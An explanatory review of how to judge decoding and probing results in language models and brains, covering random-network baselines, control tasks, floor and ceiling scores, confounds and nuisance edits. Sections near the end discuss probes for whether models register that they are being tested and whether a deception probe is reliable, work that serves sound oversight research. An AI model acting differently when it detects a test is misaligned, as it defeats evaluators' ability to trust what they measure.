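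A significant permutation test is easy to get with a language model, and it is weak evidence that the model computes the variable. On 10,000 test sentences, 51% accuracy is two standard deviations above chance. Shuffling the labels also breaks every link between text and label, including trivial ones. If positive film reviews contain the word "wonderful" more often, a decoder trained on any activations that preserve some trace of the word will pass the test.

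### Networks with random weights

A stricter baseline keeps the text and labels but removes what the network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) begins by replacing the weights of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with random numbers. The researchers fed this randomized network 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations at each layer over the tokens of each sentence. Several components of these averages correlated with whether the review was positive or negative at p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment with what the paper calls "nontrivial" accuracy.

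The paper deliberately repeats the salmon error in its correlations, which it says are unlikely to survive a correction for multiple tests. The probe's accuracy, however, can be real, and better statistics would not remove it. The salmon's brain had no access to the photographs, but the random network received the reviews. The network turns each word into a fixed vector, and the average of those vectors depends on which words were in the sentence. A probe can therefore learn from labelled examples that the pattern left by "awful" goes with bad reviews.

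The researchers therefore ran a test that used random networks instead of shuffled labels. They trained probes with 1,000 sentences on every layer of the real BERT and on 100 copies with fresh random weights. The probes beat guessing by a wide margin on every layer of the real BERT, but they did not do significantly better on any layer than probes on the random copies. The advantage over the copies did grow in the later layers, so the real BERT may well hold more information about sentiment than this test could detect, but the probes' success isn't evidence that it does.

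Trained layers scored higher than random ones on two other tasks. For parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), BERT's middle layers beat the random copies, though by much less than they beat guessing. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small model Pythia-160m. The score was R², the share of the target's variation that the predictions account for, which is 0 for a decoder that always predicts the average. Here the researchers kept the trained vector for each token and randomised only the layers after it, which isolates what those layers contribute. The token vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and random layers lowered this to about 0.38. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was far too large to be due to chance.

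Methods that need no labels have the same problem. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few components out of a large dictionary. Ideally, each component matches one concept. To check this, researchers commonly have a language model read texts that activate a component and explain what it responds to. A language model then uses the explanation to judge which marked words activated the component. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions with random weights. In the largest model, the explanations for trained and random versions got similar AUROC scores. Only a version that received a new random vector every time a word appeared scored near chance.

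Explanations of components in random networks can be correct, because a component that responds to a single word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each component's activity was spread across tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained networks but stayed low in random ones, which suggests that only the trained networks were building more abstract features. The explanation score does not measure this difference. Random networks also do not always match trained ones. The gap between them was wider in the smaller models, and Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and others in which sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing networks than in random ones.

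Neuroscience has no close equivalent of this baseline, because researchers cannot scramble the connections in a person's visual cortex and then show that person the same pictures. Recordings from before a stimulus are no substitute because, like the salmon scans, they contain no information about the stimulus.

### Control tasks

A probe learns from labels, so some of its success may be its own work. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn when there is nothing linguistic to find. Their network was ELMo, a language model from 2018, and the real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always be a preposition. A probe can learn such labels only by recognising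 each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The larger probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task but could memorise much more. With ten hidden units, the probe still reached 97.2% on the real task, and its selectivity rose to 16.6. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, did not reliably increase selectivity.

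Selectivity can also change how researchers compare layers. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained version that kept only ELMo's vectors for individual words. Selectivity differed much more, at 31.4 for the second layer and 20.6 for the untrained version. Hewitt and Liang conclude that words are harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe there must rely more on the grammatical information the network has computed.

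The control accuracy of 71.2% measures a probe's capacity to memorise. It is not a baseline for the real task, where a probe that only memorised words would score much higher, because most English words nearly always belong to the same part of speech. A researcher still has to find out separately how much memorising would help on the real task.

The control score may also measure more than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses prompts to get the part of speech from the language model. The method's accuracy on random labels was 74.48%, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. That small gap made it the least selective method in the study, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that the network contributes nothing to accuracy on random labels.

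Researchers still use control tasks, sometimes adapted to a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. As one control, the researchers shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than that of these controls by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, so position cannot explain all of their success.

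### Activations contain no more than the input

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the reasoning behind control tasks. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a successful probe shows that the network encodes linguistic structure or has merely learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. On their view, probing is an attempt to measure mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation R reduces uncertainty about the target T:

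I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the target before the activation is known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. No probe can extract more information about the target than the activation contains, so every probe gives a lower bound on that information, apart from sampling error, and the most accurate probe gives the tightest bound. Researchers should therefore use the best probe they can train, however complex.

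This argument has an awkward consequence, which the paper also proves. A network computes its activations from the sentence S and nothing else. According to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing can lose information about a target but never add any:

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, which is a mild assumption, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the raw text. The same is true of a network with random weights, as long as it keeps different sentences distinct. Measuring this information with the best possible probe therefore wouldn't show what a network has learned.

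A network can change how easily a decoder extracts the information in its input. A city's name determines where it is, but no decoder can work out the coordinates of an unfamiliar city from the letters alone. If a linear probe can read them from an activation, the network has done something useful. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a better definition of ease of extraction. Hewitt and Liang's preference for simple probes makes sense as a rough attempt to measure that ease, even though the argument about information gives no reason to prefer them.

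Pimentel and colleagues also proposed a more practical baseline, a probe given only the word instead of the full activation. For parts of speech, probes on BERT's activations beat this baseline in only five of eleven languages. In theory, the full activation can never do worse than the word alone, so the other six results partly reflect how well the probes had learned. For grammatical relations between words, probes on BERT's activations beat the baseline in every language, but by at most 12%.

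The inequality is harder to apply to brains because a person's brain activity also depends on their memories, their mood and what they were doing a moment ago. It can therefore contain information that is not in the stimulus, such as information about a decision.

### Floors and ceilings

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns these ideas into a scale for probe scores. The researcher first declares a set of simple inputs, O, which leaves out the computation in question. The floor is the best score that a decoder can reach from O, and the ceiling is the best score it can reach from the full input, I. For a numerical target T,

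floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

which is the share of the target's variance that O explains. The ceiling uses the same formula with I in place of O. Garg then computes how far up the range between them the probe has climbed:

U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A value of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple inputs allow, and 1 means it recovers everything the full input could provide. Garg estimates the floor by training several kinds of decoder on O and testing the best one on held-out data.

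The meaning of a raw score on this scale depends on the baseline. Garg tested whether scGPT, a network trained on gene activity in single cells, encodes how much a gene's activity truly varies between cells. The probe's R² was 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. But technical details of the measurement alone gave an R² of 0.60 on the first and 0.13 on the second, and U was 0.57 and 0.52, respectively.

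A change in the data can lower R² by lowering the ceiling. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies and probed them for the total weight that the studies deserved. When the studies became noisier, R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the noisier studies contained less information about the answer. U hardly changed, going from 0.78 to 0.82, so the drop in R² does not show that the network had stopped computing the quantity properly.

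### Four published claims

Garg also applied the method to four well-known claims about language models. For three of them, nobody can compute the ceiling, because predicting where a city is or whether a statement is true takes knowledge from outside the probe's training data. Garg sets these ceilings to 1, the highest possible score, which makes U smaller whenever the probe is above the floor. The table gives the main results, and for places and truth it shows the scores of the largest model tested.

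| Target | Inputs for the floor | Floor | Probe | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places (R²) | Letter sequences in the name | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| New York City places (R²) | Letter sequences in the name | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Othello board, black or white (accuracy) | Who placed each disc, and when | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello board, mine or theirs (accuracy) | Who placed each disc, and when | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
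| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons (accuracy) | Wording of the statement | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| User's age group (accuracy) | Wording of the conversation | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |

The first claim, by Gurnee and Tegmark, is that Meta's Llama-2 models represent where places are. A decoder that uses only the two- to four-letter sequences in place names reaches an R² of 0.61 for places around the world, presumably because names from the same region tend to look alike. The probes still do much better, with 0.88 for the smallest Llama-2 model and 0.91 for the largest, so this part of the claim holds up. It does not hold up within New York City, where the smallest model's 0.22 is below the score from spelling alone and the largest model's 0.36 is inside that score's confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. Borough names and numbers in the place names could account for both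 models' scores.

The second claim, reported by Li and others, is that probes can read the state of the board from the activations of a network trained only on lists of Othello moves. In Othello, a player flips the opponent's discs by trapping them between two of their own. Garg's floor uses who placed each disc and when, but ignores all flips, and it gets 80% of squares right. A linear probe for black, white or empty gets 74%, so its score is no evidence that the network keeps track of flips.

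Nanda and others had changed the labels to "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move. With these labels a linear probe gets 99%, far above a floor of 81%, so the network does keep track of flips. Whether "mine" means black depends on whose turn it is, and a linear probe cannot make that switch. The negative U for black and white therefore reflects the choice of labels more than the network.

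A negative U can also come from an unfair comparison. Garg's floor for black and white came from a nonlinear decoder, while the probe was linear. With a linear decoder for both, the floor drops to 0.76 and U rises to −0.07, so the probe still has no advantage. Garg then gave a linear decoder both the simple inputs and the activations, in case each held information the other lacked. Adding the activations lowered accuracy by 0.001 for black and white and raised it by 0.18 for mine and theirs.

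The choice of simple inputs matters more. A nonlinear probe for black and white scores 0.89. With only the move number and the square's position as inputs, the floor is 0.62 and U is 0.72. Adding who placed each disc, and when, raises the floor to 0.80 and lowers U to 0.45. Both values of U are correct, but they are relative to different inputs, so Garg recommends that researchers declare the floor before they look at the probe's score and report several floors when there is no obvious choice.

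For the third claim, Marks and Tegmark had reported that language models separate true statements from false ones along a single direction. Wording alone predicts truth at close to chance in most of their datasets, but it reaches 97% to 99% in two datasets of statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. A probe trained and tested on either set is therefore weak evidence for the claim. But when the researchers trained a probe on both sets and tested it on statements about Spanish translations, it was right 97% of the time, while a decoder trained on the wording performed at chance.

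Probes trained only on "larger than" statements transferred poorly to "smaller than" statements, scoring 7% in a 13-billion-parameter model and 55% in a 70-billion-parameter one. The wording decoder scored 0% because the cues it had learned now indicated the wrong answer, and the smaller model's probe had evidently learned something similar. The evidence for a general truth direction is therefore strong for some combinations of training and test data and absent for others.

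The fourth claim, by Chen and others, is that a chatbot builds an internal model of its user. Their probes predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy. A simple classifier given only the words of the conversation reaches 92% to 98%, and each probe score lies within the classifier's 95% confidence interval. U is uninformative here because the floor and ceiling are so close that a difference of one percentage point changes U drastically.

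Language models wrote the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the text was full of clues to that attribute. When Garg trained the word classifier on conversations from one language model and tested it on conversations from another, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so some of the clues were habits of the model that wrote the text. Llama-2-Chat may still represent its users' attributes, but testing this would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal them.

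With any floor, a network might compute a variable in full and still give a probe score at the floor, if the simple inputs predict the variable just as well. A high U shows that the activations offer something the floor's decoder could not learn from the simple inputs, but not that the network uses it. U can also be too high, because a better decoder might raise the floor.

### The noise ceiling in neuroscience

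Neuroscientists have long judged encoding models against a ceiling, the most variance a model could explain. To estimate it, they present the same stimulus several times and measure how much of the brain's response repeats. The rest varies between trials, and a model given only the stimulus cannot predict it. If 40% of a voxel's variance repeats, a model that explains 30% of the total variance has explained three quarters of what it could.

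This noise ceiling doesn't help with a language model, because the model's whole response repeats when the input does. Garg's ceiling depends on how much the input reveals about the target, so it applies to both networks and brains. Garg tested it on recordings from an animal's somatosensory cortex, the part of the brain that registers touch and the position of the limbs. The animal held a handle that sometimes gave its arm a sudden push, and the target was the change in force on the handle over the next tenth of a second. Predicting this change from the arm's position, movement and force before the push gave a floor of about 0.1. Adding the direction and strength of the push gave a ceiling of nearly 1. A decoder trained on the neural activity scored 72% of the way from floor to ceiling for force along one axis and 53% along the other. A decoder could exceed this ceiling in a brain, because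 the neurons may carry information about the body that the researchers did not measure.

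## Does the decoder read the variable or something correlated with it?

A decoder can score far above every baseline by reading the wrong signal. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2018) gives the example of a decoder that uses grey matter scans to tell people with schizophrenia from healthy volunteers. Schizophrenia is more common in men and often occurs together with substance abuse. Both gender and substance abuse affect grey matter, so the decoder may be detecting either of them instead of the illness. The paper defines a confound as a variable that correlates with the target, affects the brain data, and is not what the researcher wants to study. The last condition depends on the researcher's aim, since someone studying substance abuse could treat schizophrenia as the confound. A baseline computed from simple inputs will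 expose a confound only if those inputs include it.

### Accuracy has no direction

Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, showed that common decoding methods are affected by confounds that an ordinary comparison of average activity removes. In their case study, they decoded which of two rules a person was following, and the confound was reaction time.

Suppose, for example, that 20 people follow rule A on some trials and rule B on others. Ten of them take 100 milliseconds longer to respond under rule A, and the other ten are slower by the same amount under rule B. One voxel's response doesn't depend on the rule itself, but it rises by one unit for every extra 100 milliseconds of reaction time. Trial-to-trial noise in the voxel's response has a standard deviation of one unit.

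An ordinary analysis subtracts each person's average response under rule B from their average under rule A. The expected difference is +1 in ten people and −1 in the other ten, so the group average is zero and the analysis correctly finds no effect of the rule. A decoder trained separately on each person can use a difference in either direction. With a threshold halfway between the two averages, it classifies about 69% of trials correctly in each of the 20 people, so the group average is also 69%. If four voxels respond this way with independent noise, accuracy rises to 84%. Comparing the group's average reaction times would not reveal the problem, because they are the same under both rules.

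In a 2014 comment on this work, Woolgar, Golland and Bode trace the problem to "directionless summary statistics". Accuracy measures how well two conditions can be separated, regardless of which one produced more activity, so opposite effects in different people add up instead of cancelling. For the same reason, the standard precaution of counterbalancing across participants can fail. If half the participants press a button with their left hand for rule A and the other half use their right, the effect of the hand cancels in a comparison of group averages. But within each person the rule and the hand always go together, so a decoder can identify the rule by detecting the hand.

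When Todd and colleagues removed the effect of reaction time from their data, decoding fell to chance in many of the voxels where it had succeeded. They limited their warning to claims about representation. In a passage quoted by Discover magazine, they say that claims of the form "Brain region A can predict behavior Y" are not problematic.

### Removing a confound after the scan

Snoek and colleagues compared several remedies on structural brain scans of 122 women and 95 men. They decoded each person's gender, with brain size as the confound because men have larger brains on average. They first trained a decoder on brain size alone, as Görgen and others had recommended. It scored about 0.8, where chance is 0.5, so a decoder could do well on the scans without using any local difference in anatomy.

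Researchers can't control for brain size by adding it to the decoder's inputs. In an ordinary regression, adding a control variable adjusts the estimated effects of the other variables, which are what the researcher reports. A decoding study instead reports overall accuracy, which tends to rise when the decoder gets another input that predicts the target.

Another remedy is to discard participants until brain size and gender are no longer significantly correlated. For the grey-matter scans, this left 117 of the 217 people. In many of the analyses, the decoder's score rose even though it had lost a useful cue and almost half its data. The discarded people were disproportionately hard to classify. In a simulation chosen to show the effect at its largest, the decoder misclassified 75% of the discarded cases and 20% of the rest, and discarding raised its accuracy from 59% to 80%.

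Snoek and colleagues call this an indirect form of circular analysis, because researchers use the whole dataset, including the test cases, to decide which participants to keep. However, when the simulated data contained almost no real signal, accuracy stayed at chance. Success on the reduced sample is therefore some evidence that the scans contain information beyond the confound, but the score overestimates decoding accuracy in the full population.

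Perhaps the most common remedy is to subtract the confound's effect from each voxel. The researcher fits a straight line that predicts the voxel's value from brain size and keeps only what the line fails to predict:

corrected value = original value − (a + b × brain size)

When Snoek and colleagues fitted these lines to all 217 people before cross-validation, the decoder scored below chance in every white-matter analysis and some of the grey-matter ones. In simulations with 1,000 features of pure noise and a confound that matched the target perfectly, accuracy was 0%.

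The subtraction leaves each voxel uncorrelated with brain size across the whole dataset, and so almost uncorrelated with anything that closely tracks brain size. Suppose a voxel's corrected values are slightly higher for men in the training set. Because the overall correlation with sex is near zero, they must be slightly lower for men in the test set. The decoder therefore learns a pattern from the training set that is reversed in the test set.

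The solution is to estimate a and b from the training set in each fold, then apply the same values to the test set. With this change, decoding accuracy on pure noise was at chance. On the real scans, the decoder scored lower than it had without correction but still above chance, so the scans seem to contain some information about gender beyond overall brain size. The method works only for measured confounds, and it removes only their linear effects, so a nonlinear decoder might still detect the rest.

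Todd and colleagues subtracted the effect of reaction time from all their data at once, so the method's bias may explain some of the decoding that disappeared. Woolgar and colleagues instead accounted for reaction time while estimating the activity patterns, before any decoding, and could still decode rules in many parts of the brain. It is therefore less clear that reaction time explained the original rule decoding, though the argument that accuracy has no direction is unaffected.

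### When the electrodes pick up the voice

Recording equipment can introduce a confound too. To build implants for people who have lost their speech, researchers record brain signals from patients who can still talk and train decoders to predict the sound of the patients' voices from those signals. These decoders often use high-gamma activity, which *High-resolution neural recordings improve the accuracy of speech decoding* measures between 70 and 150 Hz. The fundamental frequency of the human voice, which we hear as pitch, is in much the same range.

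Roussel and colleagues (2020), in *Observation and assessment of acoustic contamination of electrophysiological brain signals*, found signs that voices were leaking into recordings of brain activity. Their analysis and a replication outside the body suggest that sound waves shake the cables and connectors, which turn the vibration into electrical noise. A decoder can then predict the voice from this noise rather than from brain activity.

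To detect the leak, researchers compare the electrode signal with a microphone recording:

1. Measure how strong each frequency is over time in both recordings.
2. Correlate every frequency in the sound with every frequency in the electrode signal, which gives a grid of correlations.
3. Average the correlations on the grid's diagonal, where the two frequencies match.
4. Shuffle the grid thousands of times and count how often the shuffled diagonal has an average as high as the real one.

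Brain activity related to speech may rise and fall with the voice, but there is no obvious reason for it to match the sound at each frequency. A high average on the diagonal therefore points to contamination.

Roussel and colleagues screened datasets from five centres and found significant contamination in several datasets from three of them. In one heavily contaminated recording, adding high-gamma activity made a linear decoder much better at predicting the sound of speech. In a recording without significant contamination, it helped very little. They do not dispute that high-gamma activity contains real information about speech, but they argue that researchers cannot assume a recording is clean without checking.

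Later studies have made such checks. *Online speech synthesis using a chronically implanted brain–computer interface* reports that one channel was probably contaminated on three recording days, so the researchers replaced it with the average of its neighbours. *High‐density intracranial recordings reveal a distinct site in anterior dorsal precentral cortex* reports no sign of the artefact in participants who watched a film. The correlation between sound and brain signal varied widely across the film, although sound was present throughout, and the correlation was at lower frequencies than the contamination Roussel and colleagues reported. The Boston hospital Mass General describes two further controls, recording from blank pins on the connector and attaching vibration sensors to the equipment.

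Contamination is a problem even for researchers who care only about prediction, because a decoder that relies on vibration from the speaker's voice won't have that signal when the implant is in someone who cannot speak.

### Two scores with the same AUROC

Recordings from a language model have no such artefact, because software copies the activations exactly. Confounds come instead from the texts used to train and test a probe. Like a decoder trained on one person, a probe can use any correlation in its training data, and no group average will cancel the effect.

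Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows with a small example why AUROC cannot detect the problem. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and let N be the same for the food. Compare two scores:

s₁ = T

s₂ = T + αN, where 0 < α < 1

If α is 0.8, a review that praises only the food gets 0.8 on the second score, and a review that praises only the service gets 1. Every review with good service therefore outranks every review with bad service on both scores, so both have an AUROC of 1. But changing only a review's opinion of the food moves the second score by 0.8 and leaves the first the same.

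Klein calls N a nuisance and tested how much real probes respond to one. The probes used activations from two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the tokens of each text. In each setting Klein fitted 70 standard probes, varying the layer, method and regularisation. Klein chose training texts in which the nuisance agreed with the target 90% of the time. In the restaurant reviews, 90% of those with good service also had good food, and 90% of those with bad service had bad food.

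Klein then measured how far each probe's score moved when an edit changed only the nuisance:

shift = average change in score ÷ average gap in score between the two target classes

Klein counts a change as positive if it goes in the direction the training correlation predicts. A shift of 0 means no net effect, and a shift of 1 means changing the nuisance moves the score as much as changing the target does.

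### Editing only the nuisance

The restaurant reviews came from a dataset in which people had already rewritten reviews to change one opinion at a time. For the other three settings, a language model made the edits:

- In biographies of surgeons and nurses, it swapped the person's first name, pronouns and other gendered words.
- In one set of product reviews, it added or removed negation, for example by changing "doesn't work" to "fails".
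- In another set, it added or removed references to the writer, for example by changing "Would recommend" to "I would recommend".

Such edits can easily change more than intended. Two language models therefore judged each pair of texts without being told which one was edited or what was supposed to differ. Klein kept an edit only if both models judged that the target was unchanged, the text still read fluently, and there was no other major change in meaning. The edit also had to change the nuisance, which Klein checked with word lists for the product reviews. For comparison, placebo edits replaced neutral words with synonyms.

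The table shows the shifts for probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best one, within a margin of 0.01.

| Target | Nuisance | Edits kept | Shift, Qwen | Shift, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 41% | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 93% | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Negative product review | Negation | 58% | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
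| Negative product review | First person | 68% | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

Changing the opinion of the food moved the scores of some of the most accurate service probes on Qwen more than four-fifths of the way from one service class to the other. Placebo edits had little effect, with median changes between 0.01 and 0.06. The best AUROC for distinguishing surgeons from nurses was 0.998 in both models. On Qwen, 65 of the 70 standard probes were equivalent to the best, yet some were more than four times as sensitive to gender as others.

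Picking the most accurate probe does not reliably help. The rank correlation between AUROC and the shift ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings. Checking that a probe responds to the target is not enough either. All the service probes with near-best AUROC responded strongly when an edit changed the opinion of the service, with shifts between 0.84 and 1.19. But their responses to changes in the food ranged from almost none to 0.89.

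An appendix describes a setting with more serious consequences, in which the target was whether an online comment was toxic and the nuisance variable was whether it mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people. When the two were correlated in the training data, the most accurate probes tended to rank harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither. The edits worked less well in this setting because swapping the name of a group often changes what a comment claims. The judges accepted only 13% of swaps in one direction and 29% in the other, so Klein treats the setting as secondary.

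### Where the sensitivity comes from

A probe might respond to food because it learned to during training, or because the language model itself mixes the two opinions. The product reviews help to separate these explanations. Negation appears in 64% of the negative reviews and 30% of the positive ones, while first-person words appear about equally often in both, at 66% and 68%. When Klein built the same 90% agreement into the training texts, the median shift was 0.12 to 0.17 for first person and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. Negation should have had the larger effect if the probes were merely picking up a natural link, so the selection of training texts had evidently created the reliance on first-person words.

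Klein then trained probes on texts where the target and nuisance were uncorrelated. For gender, negation and first person, the shifts of the near-best probes fell to within 0.08 of zero. For food, they fell to between 0.02 and 0.28 on Qwen. Individual edits to the food still moved the service score up or down by a median of 0.25, though these changes mostly cancelled in the average.

Some of what remains may come from the language model itself. In its activations, the direction that separates good from bad service has a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83 with the direction that separates good from bad food (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). A probe that takes the difference between the average activations for good and bad service will therefore also respond to food, even if its training data are balanced.

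Balanced training data may not always be available, so Klein also tested other ways to choose a probe. One method picks the probe with the best AUROC on development texts where the target and nuisance disagree, such as reviews that praise the service and criticise the food. This requires labels for the nuisance but no edited texts. On Qwen, the method lowered the average shift from 0.69 to 0.54 for food and from 0.22 to 0.13 for gender. The average loss in AUROC across the four settings was at most 0.012.

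Klein also fitted probes after removing the directions in the activations that separate the nuisance classes. When these probes were added to the candidates, the same selection rule lowered the shifts on Qwen to 0.34 for food and 0.03 for gender, with an average drop in performance of no more than 0.007. For service and food, even the best candidate left a substantial effect.

The edits are imperfect. The two judges often disagreed, and two other language models rated 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits as faulty. The restaurant reviews allow a better check because people had labelled the opinions in each version, and by those labels 94% of the accepted edits worked as intended. Klein also tested only linear probes on two fairly small models. Edits can test only for nuisance variables that someone has thought of, so a deception probe that passes an edit test for hostile tone could still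 rely on the topic of the conversation.

Neuroscientists can use edited stimuli too, but they would have to average over many noisy trials to measure a small change in a decoder's output. They also cannot edit a confound such as reaction time, because the person produces it. In a language model, comparing any text with its edited version gives the exact change in the decoder's output.

### Probes trained without labels

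Researchers need labels to train an ordinary probe, but for some questions nobody has reliable ones. If the aim is to learn what a language model knows, human labels record what people believe. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method called contrast-consistent search that needs no labels. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and gives the model two versions, one answered "Yes" and the other "No". A probe turns the two activations into probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, that each answer is true. Training minimises

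[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second is small when one of them is close to zero, which prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. The hope was that few features other than the model's knowledge would satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can satisfy both terms of the loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, if a probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions that contain the letter z, and the reverse for all others, both terms are exactly zero, although the probe has nothing to do with truth. The proof shows that such a solution exists, but not that training will find it, so the researchers also ran experiments.

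In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave the language model Chinchilla film reviews, and the probes were supposed to find whether each review was positive. When the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, identified the added word with 100% accuracy. In another experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. The researchers acknowledge that these probes may have detected only whether her opinion matched the answer in the prompt. Simpler methods that look for the largest difference among the activations, without any consistency condition, also failed in both experiments.

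A probe trained with correct labels did well in all the experiments, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews. The unlabelled methods had found whichever feature was most prominent. A correlated nuisance variable can distort a labelled probe, but the labels still specify the target. Without labels, a method can find a feature that has no correlation with the target instead of the target itself.

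### Directions that depend on the prompt

Researchers also commonly build probes from two sets of prompts. To find out whether a model represents that it is being tested, for example, they average its activations over prompts openly presented as tests, then subtract its average over prompts that look like ordinary use. They score the resulting direction by how well it separates new examples of the two kinds. Studies by Chaudhary and others and by Manek compared this score across models of different sizes and reached opposite conclusions about whether it rises or falls with size.

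*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) tested whether the wording of the prompts could explain the disagreement. Noël wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs around identical task texts. On four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between score and model size was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15, ranging from −0.99 to +0.94. The results of both published studies fall within this range. Even three pairs with the same test announcement had correlations of +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82.

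The directions also changed with the wording of the framings. When Noël built a direction twice from the same pair of framings, using different task texts each time, the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average similarity of 0.37.

Differences between models accounted for just 0.8% of the variance in the score. Much of the rest came from differences in how each model responded to each wording, so that one wording ranked the models differently from another. More test items cannot fix this, as a standard formula for the reliability of a comparison shows:

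reliability = M / (M + W/k + I/n + R/(kn))

Here M is the variance between models, W is the variance from models responding differently to different wordings, I is the variance from models responding differently to different test items, and R is the remaining variance. There are k wordings and n sets of test items. Increasing n shrinks only the last two terms. With one wording, reliability was 0.018, and unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021. Unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.54, below the conventional standard of 0.80. These figures come from four models. Two other model families showed the same pattern with different magnitudes, and for one of them about ten wordings would reach 0.80.

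The standard test set for this method has a confound as well. Its examples of tests are artificial multiple-choice questions, while its examples of ordinary use are real user requests. A classifier that only counts words separates them with an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choice" and "write". Researchers report the largest distance from an AUROC of 0.5, above or below, at any layer, so the score, like decoding accuracy, doesn't show which way the effect goes. When Noël scrambled the labels used to build Manek's directions, the new directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

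Noël's results leave open whether models register that they are being tested, and whether larger models do so more. Chaudhary and others reported a correlation of 0.60 between score and size across 15 models, which fell only to 0.56 when Noël corrected for picking the best layer. Noël could not run the scrambled-label test on those models because it would have required the original prompts and new activations from models with up to 70 billion parameters.

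## Does the decoder work on material unlike its training set?

Researchers usually test a decoder on held-out data from the same experiment. A confound that runs through the whole experiment helps the decoder on held-out items as much as on training items, so the score does not reveal it. The held-out items may also be near-copies of training items, such as recordings made a second apart or sentences from the same text. Even when they are new, they may belong to the few kinds of picture or prompt that the training set covers, yet readers take the score as evidence about pictures or prompts in general.

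### Forty kinds of object in forty blocks

In 2017 Spampinato and others reported that a neural network could identify which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at. Its input was electroencephalography (EEG), a recording of voltages on the scalp. Six people each viewed 2,000 photographs, 50 of each kind, for half a second per photograph. The network was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 2.5% expected by chance.

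Participants saw all 50 photographs of one kind in a single block, followed by ten seconds of blank screen before the next kind. The researchers set aside a tenth of the photographs for testing, so every test photograph came from a block that also supplied training photographs. EEG drifts slowly as the contact between electrode and skin changes and people shift their posture. A classifier can use this drift to tell which block a recording came from, and so name the object without using any response to the picture.

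Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, tested this explanation. When they reran the published code on the published data, accuracy was 93.7%. It was still 92.9% when the network received only a single millisecond of signal from a random moment in each trial, so the network did not need to track the brain's response to a picture over time. They then recorded a new person viewing the same photographs twice, once in the original blocks and once in random order. Their best classifier was right every time on the block recording, but all five classifiers performed at chance on the random-order recording.

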